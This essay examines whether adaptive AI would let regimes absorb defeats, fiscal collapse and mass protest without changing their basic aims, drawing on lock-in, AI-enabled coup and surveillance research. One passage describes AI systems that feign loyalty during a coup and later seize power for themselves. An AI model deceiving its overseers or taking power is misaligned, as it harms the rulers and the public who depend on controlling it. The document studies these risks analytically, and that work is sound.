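# Crises that made regimes change their basic aims, and whether adaptive AI would absorb them

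## What it means for a regime to change its aims rather than its methods

Governments often change their methods, but a system of government rarely changes its basic aims. The Soviet Union did both. In the spring of 1921, with peasants in revolt and the sailors of the Kronstadt naval base in open mutiny, Lenin's party replaced grain seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what they had left. It also made private trade, which it had set out to abolish, legal again. This was a change of method meant to keep the Communist Party in power, and it did. The change of aims came in March 1990, when the leadership gave up the party's exclusive claim to rule. On its proposal, the Soviet parliament removed the party's guaranteed monopoly of power from the constitution.

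Changes like the one of 1990 have often followed a disaster, such as a lost war, an empty treasury, or crowds that the police could not or would not disperse. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a state run by AI might keep improving its methods while its aims stayed fixed. It might then prevent or survive such disasters, removing the pressure that made bad regimes change their aims in the past.

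### Regimes, aims and crises

A regime here means the people and institutions that hold ultimate power in a country, and the rules by which they hold it and pass it on. It is narrower than the state, which the political scientist Peter Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, describes as a nation's executive, legislative and judicial apparatus. Much of that apparatus, including tax offices, can survive changes of regime. A regime is also broader than the current cabinet. Britain, for example, has changed governments dozens of times without changing regime.

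A regime's basic aims, or ends, are what it exists to achieve or protect, such as empire, racial rule or one-party rule. Its means are the policies, institutions and methods it uses to pursue them. The distinction is open to dispute, since a Bolshevik in 1921 would have called party rule itself a means to communism. One way to settle such cases is to look at what a leadership keeps when it cannot keep everything. In 1921 the Bolshevik leadership kept party rule and gave up the economic doctrine. *A Political Vision for the Organic Model* (Hoffert, 1975) quotes a definition from the political scientist Karl Deutsch that suits this test: a value, in its crudest form, is a "repetitive preference" for one class of messages or data. Repeated choices that involve sacrifice are better evidence of a basic aim than a single choice, but interpreting them still takes judgement. Gorbachev hoped in 1990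 that the party could keep leading by winning votes, so he may have seen the step as another change of method, but it ended one-party rule because the party could now lose an election.

A crisis, or shock, is a military defeat, fiscal collapse or mass protest severe enough to threaten the regime's survival. A regime absorbs a crisis when it prevents, blunts or outlasts it by changing only its methods, as the Bolsheviks did. It can do this without force. In *Learning Capacity and Creativity in Politics*, Deutsch (1966) borrows an example from the historian Arnold Toynbee, in which the Athenians turned to producing olive oil and trading over long distances when their population outgrew their land.

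A correction is a change of basic aims for the better. Here, a change counts as better if the new aims call for less killing, conquest or persecution than the old ones, or give the people under the regime more power to remove their rulers. A change that is better by one test and worse by the other is mixed. Germany's change of aims in 1933 was worse by both tests.

### Feedback that seeks a goal and feedback that changes it

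A thermostat is a simple example of a system whose means are separate from its ends. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) describes a mechanical one. As the room cools, a coil made of two metals bends towards a contact screw and closes a circuit, which turns the heating on. As the room warms, the coil bends away and breaks the circuit. This is feedback, because the device changes the room's temperature, which then determines what the device does next. A person sets the target temperature from outside this loop by moving a lever that shifts the coil.

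An engineer could make the thermostat's coil more sensitive, or add a weather forecast, and the room would stay closer to the chosen temperature. Neither change would move the lever that sets that temperature. People mostly move the lever when they are uncomfortable, so a better thermostat may also lead them to check the setting less often. This problem is worse in a country, because the people who are uncomfortable usually can't change the regime's aims.

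Karl Deutsch encountered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, through Norbert Wiener, one of its pioneers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Deutsch distinguished feedback that guides a system towards a goal it already has from feedback that changes the goal. His former teaching assistant Katzenstein (2014) recalls in *Karl Deutsch* that he compared political systems to driftwood, which has no goal, and to a torpedo, which has a built-in goal it cannot change. Deutsch contrasted both with steering, which balances a system's own goals against what its surroundings require.

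His view of power follows from this. In Katzenstein's summary, the powerful can put output ahead of intake, talking rather than listening and acting out their habits rather than modifying them. In that sense, power is an inability or unwillingness to learn. A strong ruler can make everybody else adjust to bad news that would force a weak ruler to change course.

Deutsch's central thesis, according to Seibel (2012, in German), is that a system with a blocked or misdirected capacity to learn cannot survive in the long run. Too much concentrated power can make a system less sensitive to its surroundings, and on this view the great empires may have fallen because they had too much power rather than too little. The argument about AI casts doubt on this thesis. Deutsch's overly powerful regime stops taking in new information and stops revising its goals. These two failings may well go together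 in human governments, but an AI could in principle take in information very well and never change its goal. It is not obvious that such a regime would collapse because of its rigidity.

### How organisations come to revise their ends

Ernst Haas, a scholar of international organisations, calls the two kinds of change adaptation and learning in *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991). Actors adapt when they add new activities or drop old ones without questioning the values behind them. They learn when they also examine those values and redefine the organisation's ultimate purpose.

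Haas's main example is the World Bank. In 1945 its aim was to rebuild Europe quickly, by 1955 it was industrial growth in developing countries, and by 1975 it was the elimination of poverty. Haas would call this adaptation if the bank had only added new tasks to old ones. He would call it learning if the new purposes formed a connected scheme, with infrastructure serving industrial growth and growth serving the end of poverty, and if a group of experts had won acceptance for a new theory of development that justified the scheme. He judges that the bank adapted at first and later learned.

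Two details of this scheme complicate its use for regimes. First, adaptation in Haas's sense can include new ends, so long as nobody asks how they fit with the existing ones. A revolutionary party that starts to promise prosperity, and later national greatness, could end up serving aims its founders would not recognise, without ever formally deciding on them. Second, Haas attributes learning to expert knowledge rather than disaster. The World Bank was not in crisis when it took up poverty. This suggests that aims can change without a crisis, but only weakly, because nobody at the bank risked losing a country by rethinking its purpose. Haas says his typology falls short of a theory. Learning in his sense also need not be an improvement, since people can re-examine their values and adopt worse ones.

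Hall worked on a finer scale. He divided any policy into its overarching goals, the instruments that serve them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the money troubles of the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its level. He then sorted the changes in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 into three orders:

| Order of change | What changes | Hall's British cases |
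|---|---|---|
| First | Settings only | Adjustments to the minimum lending rate and the fiscal stance, many of them in the annual budget |
| Second | Instruments and settings | A new system of monetary control in 1971; cash limits on public spending in 1976 |
| Third | Goals, instruments and settings | The shift from Keynesian to monetarist policy |

All of this happened within a single British regime. Elections, Parliament and the courts carried on as before, so even the third-order change was a change of means for the regime as a whole. The scale would need another level to cover changes in basic aims. *Changing Course* (Hermann, 1990) presents a comparable scale for foreign policy, with four levels: minor adjustments, changes of program, changes of goal, and changes in a country's entire international orientation. The last of these comes closer to a change in a regime's basic aims.

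Hall also explains why small changes do not add up to large ones. Policymakers work within a policy paradigm, a framework of ideas that defines the problems and determines which goals and tools make sense. First- and second-order changes can go on for a long time without disturbing the paradigm. It falls when events pile up that it cannot explain, when the experiments meant to deal with them fail, and when its defenders lose their authority. The outcome then depends on politics, because the rival camps seldom agree on what would count as evidence. An AI could keep a paradigm in place if it adjusted settings and instruments so well that policy rarely failed, because the failures that discredit a paradigm would not accumulate.

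Later work suggests that the mechanism is looser than this. *Paradigms and Paradox*, an article on Hall's framework, treats the global financial crisis as a case that should have produced third-order change and did not, so failure on a very large scale is not sufficient. *Ideas and Policy Change* finds similar distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation, which suggests that one process may produce all three orders of change, with marginal adjustments most of the time and an occasional fundamental change. If that is right, a regime that means only to adjust its methods could still end up with new aims. But budgets are indirect evidence, since spending can jump while its purpose stays the same.

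### Rethinking and replacement

Haas and Hall write mostly about people who change their minds, or who lose an argument within institutions that survive it. Many of the best-known changes in national aims happened instead because one regime replaced another. Hitler's government never reconsidered racial rule. Germany's aims changed because the Allied armies destroyed that government and people with other aims then governed the country. In 1990, by contrast, the Soviet leaders who had been exercising the party's monopoly on power gave it up themselves.

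The two events are easy to confuse because the country's aims change in both, and because real cases mix them. Officials of a defeated regime may keep their posts and come to believe in the new order. Leaders who start rethinking their aims may lose power before they finish, as the Soviet leaders did within two years.

A regime needs different defences against being replaced and against rethinking its aims. To avoid replacement it has to win its wars, pay its soldiers and contain protests, but to avoid rethinking it has to keep its own members from doubting its aims or acting on their doubts. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, lists foreign influence among the things that have upset states, and gives examples of both dangers. Defeat in war ended the "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The economist Bryan Caplan,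 whom the study cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Better weapons would help a regime avoid military defeat but would do little to stop its members from losing faith.

### What AI would add

The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all tasks at least as well as a human. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a slightly stronger version that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A regime with such AI would not have to depend on any particular official, soldier or policeman.

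Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society, such as its rulers' values, is very likely to last for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord instead defined it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to alter. If rulers could change their aims at any moment but almost certainly never will, those aims are locked in under the first definition but may not be under Ord's.

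Whether rulers could still change a regime's aims would depend on which of two kinds of AI served it. A fixed-goal AI enforces aims written in advance, even against later rulers. A ruler-directed AI serves whatever its living rulers currently want. If the Soviet leadership of 1990 had governed through a ruler-directed AI, it could have told the system to help dismantle the party's monopoly on power, and the system would have done so. A fixed-goal AI built in Lenin's day to protect party rule would have worked against them. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change, which would make the ruler-directed kind more likely. Either kind could also suffer value drift, an unintended change over time in the aims that a person, institution or AI system acts on.

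With these terms the argument comes down to three premises:

1. Regimes have had their basic aims corrected mainly through crises.
2. Adaptive AI could absorb those crises while the aims stay fixed.
3. No other route to correction would remain.

If all three premises hold, a regime with bad aims and a capable enough AI could keep those aims indefinitely. The disagreements are about these three premises, which are less independent than they look. Caplan, for example, thinks that leadership succession did more than anything else to change communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China. If he is right, the first premise is weaker than it seems, and defending the third requires a reason why new leaders would stop bringing new aims. A fixed-goal AI would be such a reason, but a ruler-directed AI would be one only if its rulers also stopped dying or chose successors who thought exactly as they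 did.

The second premise can also be partly true. If an AI absorbed nine crises in ten, correction would still be possible but slow, and a delay of several generations could matter almost as much to the people living under the regime as no correction at all.

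## The case that adaptive AI would absorb the shocks

Rulers have tried before to hold power forever. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's article for 80,000 Hours, reports that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, took blood transfusions from young Koreans in the hope of living longer. He died anyway, and no regime has yet made itself permanent, which suggests that AI-run regimes would fall too. Writers who think AI could absorb crises respond by examining why past regimes fell. If each cause depended on some limit that AI would remove, the record is a poor guide to a regime that has the AI.

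### Four things that have upset states

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They discuss four sources of instability, without claiming the list is complete, and give a reason each might stop.

The most obvious shock is foreign intervention. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a country just by arriving. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its isolation, and it rearmed after an American fleet visited in 1853. A single world government would have no outsiders to invade or unsettle it. The three authors claim that such a government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it, but they don't predict one.

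Ageing and death also change regimes, because successors may have different views. It is unclear how much this has mattered. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that dictators usually lose power for other reasons first. AI systems don't age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places so that no accident or assassination would destroy them all.

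New technology has changed what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, so people probably came to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end once there was nothing important left to invent, but Finnveden and colleagues think it could end much sooner. An invention that suits one set of values can decide a contest only when the contestants start out roughly level, so it wouldn't help a weak faction overtake a coalition that was already far ahead and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked. Finnveden and colleagues also expect an AI's values to limit what it can do much less than people's values limit them. A human society that adopts a useful practice often picks up the values that go with it, whereas an AI could use the practice and keep its old goal.

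The remaining crises are rebellions. In some, the army or the security forces led the coup or stood by when they could have stopped it. In others, the rebels were strong enough to defeat the regime's supporters. An AI aligned with the regime would pursue the regime's goal competently and depart from it only by accident, so replacing human supporters with such systems would rule out betrayal from within. The only remaining threat would be rebels who could beat the regime at full strength, and a large enough gap in power would rule them out too.

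Clare's list is shorter. He thinks totalitarian regimes, which enforce the complete subservience of the population to the state, have ended through some mix of foreign enemies, resistance at home and failed successions. He considers world domination, but also a smaller scenario in which the government of one large country entrenches itself with technology it has bought, copied or stolen. That government would have neighbours, so it could still face foreign intervention.

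### Fewer surprises and fewer mistakes

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the Oxford research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that leaders with advanced AI would be much less likely to give up their influence by mistake. Leaders have often lost power because of events they didn't foresee, such as a drought or an invention. They have also made blunders that no opponent forced on them. Advanced AI could take in far more information than any ministry, model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead.

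If Gorbachev made the Soviet decision of 1990 expecting the party to keep leading by winning votes, he was wrong, and a good forecast would have shown him this. He might have gone ahead anyway, but a leader who meant to change only his methods would have had a strong reason to stop. If forecasts prevent a regime's mistakes, they also prevent any change of aims those mistakes would have caused.

MacAskill doesn't think that past upheaval means upheaval will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot, and he suggests that societies could settle too. The analogy shows that upheaval can end, but gives no reason to think that politics has stable states to settle into. His idea of "lock-in escape velocity" supports the argument better. A government that can secure itself for ten years might spend them finding ways to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty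 to secure forty more.

In a hypothetical example, a regime with a constant 10% chance of falling each decade would have about a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved every decade, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling. So the AI wouldn't have to absorb every crisis from the start, as long as it kept getting better at absorbing them. But nothing guarantees that the risk would keep halving, and a single early crisis could still end the regime.

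### Ruling without human supporters

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the researcher Tom Davidson for 80,000 Hours, quotes the cliché that "no person rules alone". Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes or hold the army's guns by himself. He needs many people to cooperate, so he has to care what at least some of them think.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what would happen without this constraint. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and persuasion, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. With such a workforce, a ruler could outlast a general strike and even replace the allies who had helped in the coup.

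Replacing human staff with AI also removes their ability to say no, as Davidson described to Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Soldiers are obliged to refuse illegal orders, and officials can question a doubtful instruction or carry it out slowly. A government could instead build AI systems to obey completely. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human supporters waver, and that permanent loyalty would be significantly easier to secure from AI.

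*AI-Enabled Coups* is mostly about how someone might seize power, but its reasoning also applies to a regime that already has it. It applies most directly to ruler-directed AI, which wouldn't defect as a general might but would still follow a ruler who changed their mind. MacAskill imagines a case closer to fixed-goal AI, in which Stalin trains an AI to imitate his personality and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

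Together, these general arguments suggest how a regime could absorb each kind of crisis, although some of the steps below go beyond what the writers claim.

### Defeat

Before starting a war, a regime that could forecast well would estimate its chances of winning, the losses it would take and who else was likely to join in, and it would drop the plans that came out badly. If it wanted an empire, it would still want one, but it would wait or pick a weaker neighbour.

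It would also have to deter attacks by others. A technological lead can help greatly with this. Clare gives the example of the Gulf War, in which American precision weapons and computing power proved overwhelming. A state with much better AI than its rivals might not have to fight, because the threat alone could make them give way.

The regime could bargain with rivals of similar strength. Governments sometimes fail to reach a deal that would suit both sides because neither trusts the other to keep it. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and law-enforcement AI to obey a shared treaty, provided each could verify the other's systems. Both would then avoid the damage of a war. If one broke out anyway, the regime could plan better and decide faster, and it could rebuild from copies of its essential systems kept in many places.

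In all these cases the regime changes its plans, weapons and treaties but keeps the purpose they serve. This is less clear when the purpose is conquest. If the forecasts for a war are poor year after year, a regime that still wants an empire may look exactly like one that has given up the idea. One way to tell them apart is to see what each does when the odds improve, but that could take a very long time.

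MacAskill also considers a world where defence is so much easier than attack that even fairly weak states can hold their territory. A regime whose basic aim was one-party rule would then be very safe from foreign armies, but one whose basic aim was empire would probably never achieve it.

### Fiscal collapse

MacAskill gives no example from public finance for his general claim about forecasting, but a system that could read tax receipts, bank records and harvest reports might project a shortfall years before the treasury ran out of money. The government could then trim subsidies gradually, or borrow while lenders still trusted it. In a sudden collapse, it would have to make all its changes at once, with fewer choices.

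Automated production would give a regime more resources. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a society with such AI could be incredibly rich, which would make stability more affordable. The regime could pay for its own protection and still let the population live very well. Without that wealth, rulers who want both prosperity and permanence might have to choose between them.

Governments' sources of revenue would change too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens, which gives them a reason to keep those citizens educated and productive. If AI did most of the work, much of the tax would come from AI and its profits. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or some other resource rather than from its people's labour.

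*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, draws the same parallel with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that such governments lose their incentive to look after their people. It overstates the case when it claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a good deal of their oil money on public jobs and services. That spending may be the more useful part of the comparison for a regime that wants to last, because it shows how a government can buy people's consent with money it didn't raise from them.

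More output doesn't guarantee a healthy budget, though. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models welfare states that pay for labour-intensive public services out of taxes. Automation shifts income towards capital, which these states tax more lightly than labour, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If public services expand along with the economy, the budget gets tighter even though revenue is rising.

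An autocracy could get around this by taxing capital more heavily, owning the AI itself or refusing to expand services, all of which an elected government might find difficult. Each would change the regime's methods rather than its basic aims. Judging by the model, though, AI wouldn't automatically rescue a treasury. The regime would have to rebuild its tax system before the old one failed, and the owners of the AI might object.

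### Mass protest

Regimes can deal with protest most easily by preventing it, and AI could help them do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will process vast amounts of data to identify dissenters, and Clare adds that lie detection could expose conspirators before they become a threat.

*AGI and Lock-in* estimates the cost of an extreme form of surveillance, in which an AI as capable as a human watches every person all the time. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour, or almost $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between roughly $300 and $15,000 per person. There weren't enough chips in 2022 to run more than a few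 million such systems, but manufacturers could make more. The authors think a regime could manage with far less surveillance than this.

If monitoring shows what people are angry about, the regime can also meet some of their demands. Writers who make this case concentrate on force and control, but concessions fit the argument well. Lenin's party made a very large one in 1921, after the revolts had started. An AI that detected the complaints earlier might identify a smaller concession that would prevent a revolt, such as cheaper bread in two cities or a new governor in one province. It could design each concession so that party rule was never open to negotiation.

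A regime could use persuasion on people whom no concession would satisfy. Clare mentions technologies that would let a regime control the information people receive. MacAskill goes much further and imagines rulers choosing the preferences of new AI systems first, and perhaps eventually those of human children. Citizens designed in this way would sincerely support the regime, and a government that knew they would never rebel wouldn't need to watch them.

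If crowds still gathered, the regime would rely on its forces. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders they thought unjust, and coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Robots and drones aligned with the regime would neither refuse nor change sides. They would make mistakes and miss some plots, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a serious attempt to overthrow the system would probably take many steps, each of which the AI might catch, and that the system could adapt after every mistake it noticed.

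The same paper also argues that rulers whose essential supporters were all reliably aligned AI would have little reason to suppress ideas, because the rest of the population couldn't threaten them. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about concessions, since regimes make concessions when they need something from people, such as work, taxes or public order. Once AI supplied those things, a ruler could ignore complaints. So a regime would probably concede most while it was still replacing its workers and soldiers with AI, and much less afterwards.

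### What the argument needs

None of this would work unless the AI was aligned with the regime. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that people today are worse at predicting and controlling advanced AI than at predicting and controlling humans. They think a regime bent on lock-in would face an easier problem than the one AI developers usually worry about, because it could use AI with roughly human ability and values close enough to its own. If it dominated the world, it could also ban competing AI and so be free to use slow, expensive methods to understand its own systems. They also suggest ways to stop the AI's values from drifting later, such as regularly resetting systems to an earlier state.

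The same authors think a failure of alignment would more likely leave misaligned AI ruling the world than bring back ordinary politics. The rulers might not see this coming. Davidson and his co-authors describe a coup that succeeds with the help of AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves.

The regime must also dominate its rivals or be safe from them. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes uncontested military and economic dominance, but even then leaves cybersecurity as an uncertainty, because a hack could do more damage where power is more centralised. MacAskill thinks one country could lock in its values at home without such dominance, and that the lock-in could last indefinitely if the country stably kept its share of world power.

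This weaker condition makes alignment harder. If a regime's serious rivals are using faster AI, it can't easily limit itself to AI that is slow but thoroughly checked. It would have to rely on systems it understood less well. So mainly regimes that have already defeated their rivals would face the easier alignment problem.

### How confident these writers are

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that such institutions are feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They are confident in their claims about storing goals and fending off disruption, but less certain of those about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

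They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely. An adaptive state, however, has to keep learning to improve its methods, and they see learning as the main risk to its goals.

MacAskill is also cautious, writing in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay, that he is not very confident that the events he describes will occur. But he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years. Davidson estimates the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over thirty years, according to the episode notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, but this estimate concerns taking power rather than keeping it.

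Clare roughly estimates a 0.3% chance that someone achieves permanent entrenchment in the next century. He multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The 5% is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. Success, as he defines it, also requires a decisive advantage over rivals, so the estimate leaves out a regime that only absorbs its crises at home for a few generations, which would be a much smaller achievement and presumably a more likely one.

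He compares his figure with an older one from Caplan, who in 2008 gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Caplan's estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Caplan also considered how cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change his estimate, and it moved only to 3% if parents controlled the technology and 10% if governments did.

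## The case that crises would still get through

To stop a rebellion early, a regime has to pick out the rebels from a far larger number of people who aren't rebelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will never do this well enough to make a regime safe. Such a system estimates how likely each person is to be a threat, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. If that score is low, the system flags more harmless people as threats (false positives), which gives them and their families a new grievance. If it is high, the system misses more real threats (false negatives), and opponents learn to organise where it doesn't monitor them.

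Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect regimes to swing between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive dates and then loosening it abruptly when backlash grows. They read China's sudden retreat from zero-covid in late 2022 as one such swing.

### Ten threats among a million people

Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of both the threats and everyone else. On average, it will catch 9.9 of the ten threats and wrongly flag 1% of the others, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a threat. Across China's 1.4 billion people, the same error rate would produce about 14 million false alarms.

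But the regime can recheck everyone the first scan flags before arresting anyone. If the second check is also 99% accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will clear all but about 100 of the 10,000.

| Independent checks | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
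| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The dilemma looks much less serious after three checks. The argument holds only if the checks tend to produce the same errors or require too many resources.

A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Someone who rents a room from an activist will appear in the same places as the activist and connect to the same wifi, so two systems trained on the same police files may both flag him. If the second check repeats a share *c* of the first scan's 10,000 false alarms, plus 1% of the rest, about 10,000 × (*c* + 0.01 × (1 − *c*)) remain. If *c* is only 10%, that leaves 1,090 people wrongly flagged instead of 100. To avoid this, the regime needs a different kind of evidence for each check, such as phone records for the first and an interview for the second.

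China already has some of this variety. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports the political scientist Minxin Pei's view that the Communist Party keeps several rival security agencies partly to avoid relying on a single stream of information. Pei adds that this makes the system labour-intensive.

Cost is a weaker defence for the sceptics. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that alerts pile up faster than human analysts can clear them. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that AI scans online posts first in China, but people still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the overall cost. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the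 cost and labour of surveillance. Both could be right, since a government may watch more people if watching each one costs less.

The second check also covers only the 10,000 people already flagged. If an AI could do a human investigator's work at the $10 an hour that *AGI and Lock-in* estimated for 2022, spending 24 hours on each person would cost $2.4 million, or $2.40 per inhabitant. No such AI existed in 2022, but the argument is about regimes that have one.

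The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the police do next. An arrest creates a grievance, but if the police only read a person's file more closely, that person may never know. A regime could require a low score for quiet monitoring and a much higher one for arrests.

### What better AI changes

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." That is true, but the result also depends on accuracy. At 99.99%, a single scan of the same million people would produce about 100 false alarms. A better system can reduce both kinds of error at once, so the ruler still has to trade one against the other, but with fewer errors either way.

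Their point about adaptation is harder to answer. Once people learn what the system looks for, they change their slang, leave their phones at home or talk in person. The 99% figure then applies only to their earlier behavior. If five of the ten real threats have learned to look harmless, the first scan clears them, so checking the flagged people again won't find them. Extra checks therefore help mostly with false positives. A capable AI might still catch the hidden five later because, as *AGI and Lock-in* points out, a serious revolt takes many steps.

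The example of ten threats fits a plot better than a mass protest. If 100,000 of the million people were ready to march, the same 99% system would flag 99,000 of them, along with only 9,000 harmless people. The regime would have a fairly good list of its opponents, but too many to arrest. Many of those who eventually march may also have had no plan to do so the day before, so the system would have had nothing to detect.

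Weber argues that human whims will keep surprising the party, and gives an example in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings. The authorities watched with cameras and drones for weeks, then shut the rides down in early November when cyclists clogged the highway. The rides are weak evidence about crises, because the cyclists carried the national flag and wanted nothing from the government, and the police did stop them. But they do suggest that watching a crowd is easier than predicting how fast it will grow. More capable AI may get better at predicting growth too, but the sceptics have a stronger case about crowds than about finding individual plotters.

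### Frightened citizens and false reports

To forecast unrest, or to find the small concession that would prevent it, a regime would have to know what its people thought. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, doubt that machine learning will provide this knowledge. Like Deutsch, they treat governments as feedback systems. If police train a model on arrest records, it directs more officers towards the groups they already suspect. Those officers make more arrests, which seem to confirm the model. The people affected can object with some chance of success in a democracy, but few dare to in an autocracy, where the officials who might notice the error share the prejudice behind it.

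Officials also send their superiors false numbers. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the problem to continue with AI, with local officials hiding alerts when Beijing wants calm and inflating them when it wants vigilance.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, concedes that he and his co-authors had made "plausibility claims", and describes a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the posts contain few examples of what they would say without that fear. In Yang's simulations, training on more of these posts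 hardly improved the model. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the authoritarian data problem: the more a regime represses, the less its AI can learn from what people say. The problem matters most in a crisis, when people suddenly write things that were missing from the training data.

The same test suggests a way around the problem. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved the model significantly. Law thinks such data only partly helps, because people inside China write in a code of puns and allusions that people outside don't need. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data won't solve the problem, but a regime can also change the source of its data. It can also run secret opinion polls, as Farrell says some autocracies already do. And because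 Yang tested a narrow tool for scoring posts, the result may not apply to a general AI. One that had read about protests all over the world might recognise a new slogan that a filter trained on Weibo would miss.

Another reply is that AI could bypass the dishonest officials. Weber counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China and notes that cameras, unlike officials, have no promotion to seek. Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, made a similar point to Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, saying that a government could get information from machines instead of from people whose incentives differ from its own. This deals with lying officials better than with frightened citizens, because a camera can record that a man attended the parade and clapped, but not whether he meant it.

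Bypassing the officials may also hurt the central leadership politically. Weber says China's security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints deflect anger from the leadership. If people knew that Beijing could see each town directly, they would have more reason to blame Beijing for what happened there.

Accurate information helps only if it reaches a ruler who will act on it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator. In the model, he then chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, they give him worse advice, and he makes worse decisions. An AI aligned with the ruler would weaken this mechanism considerably, because it could be both loyal and competent. But the ruler could still ignore its warnings or have its developers train it to flatter him.

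The bad-data argument is strong against the systems that autocracies have used so far. It is weaker against the AI that Finnveden and his co-authors imagine, and weakest against a regime that lets people complain freely about anything except its basic aims. Such a regime would still know least about how many people rejected those aims.

### Rivals with AI of their own

A regime could still lose a war to an enemy with similar AI and equally good information. Accurate forecasts might persuade the weaker side to settle before fighting, but each side would have reasons to hide its real strength, and AI could help it do so. Defeat would remain possible as long as the regime had serious rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming a regime that already dominates its rivals.

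The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power would come to dominate the world with its values intact. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that ageless AGI could preserve its rulers' values indefinitely, and that a single set of values might come to dominate the world. Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that immortality provides neither world domination nor stable values. He finds it easy to imagine many immortal powers competing forever. Firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software often changes a great deal too, and it tends to decay.

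Hanson reads MacAskill's argument as requiring a single power that somehow keeps its values stable and imposes them everywhere. The only scenario in the book that seems to Hanson remotely capable of this is a single AI quickly becoming far more able than all of humanity combined. He has long thought such a sudden takeoff unlikely.

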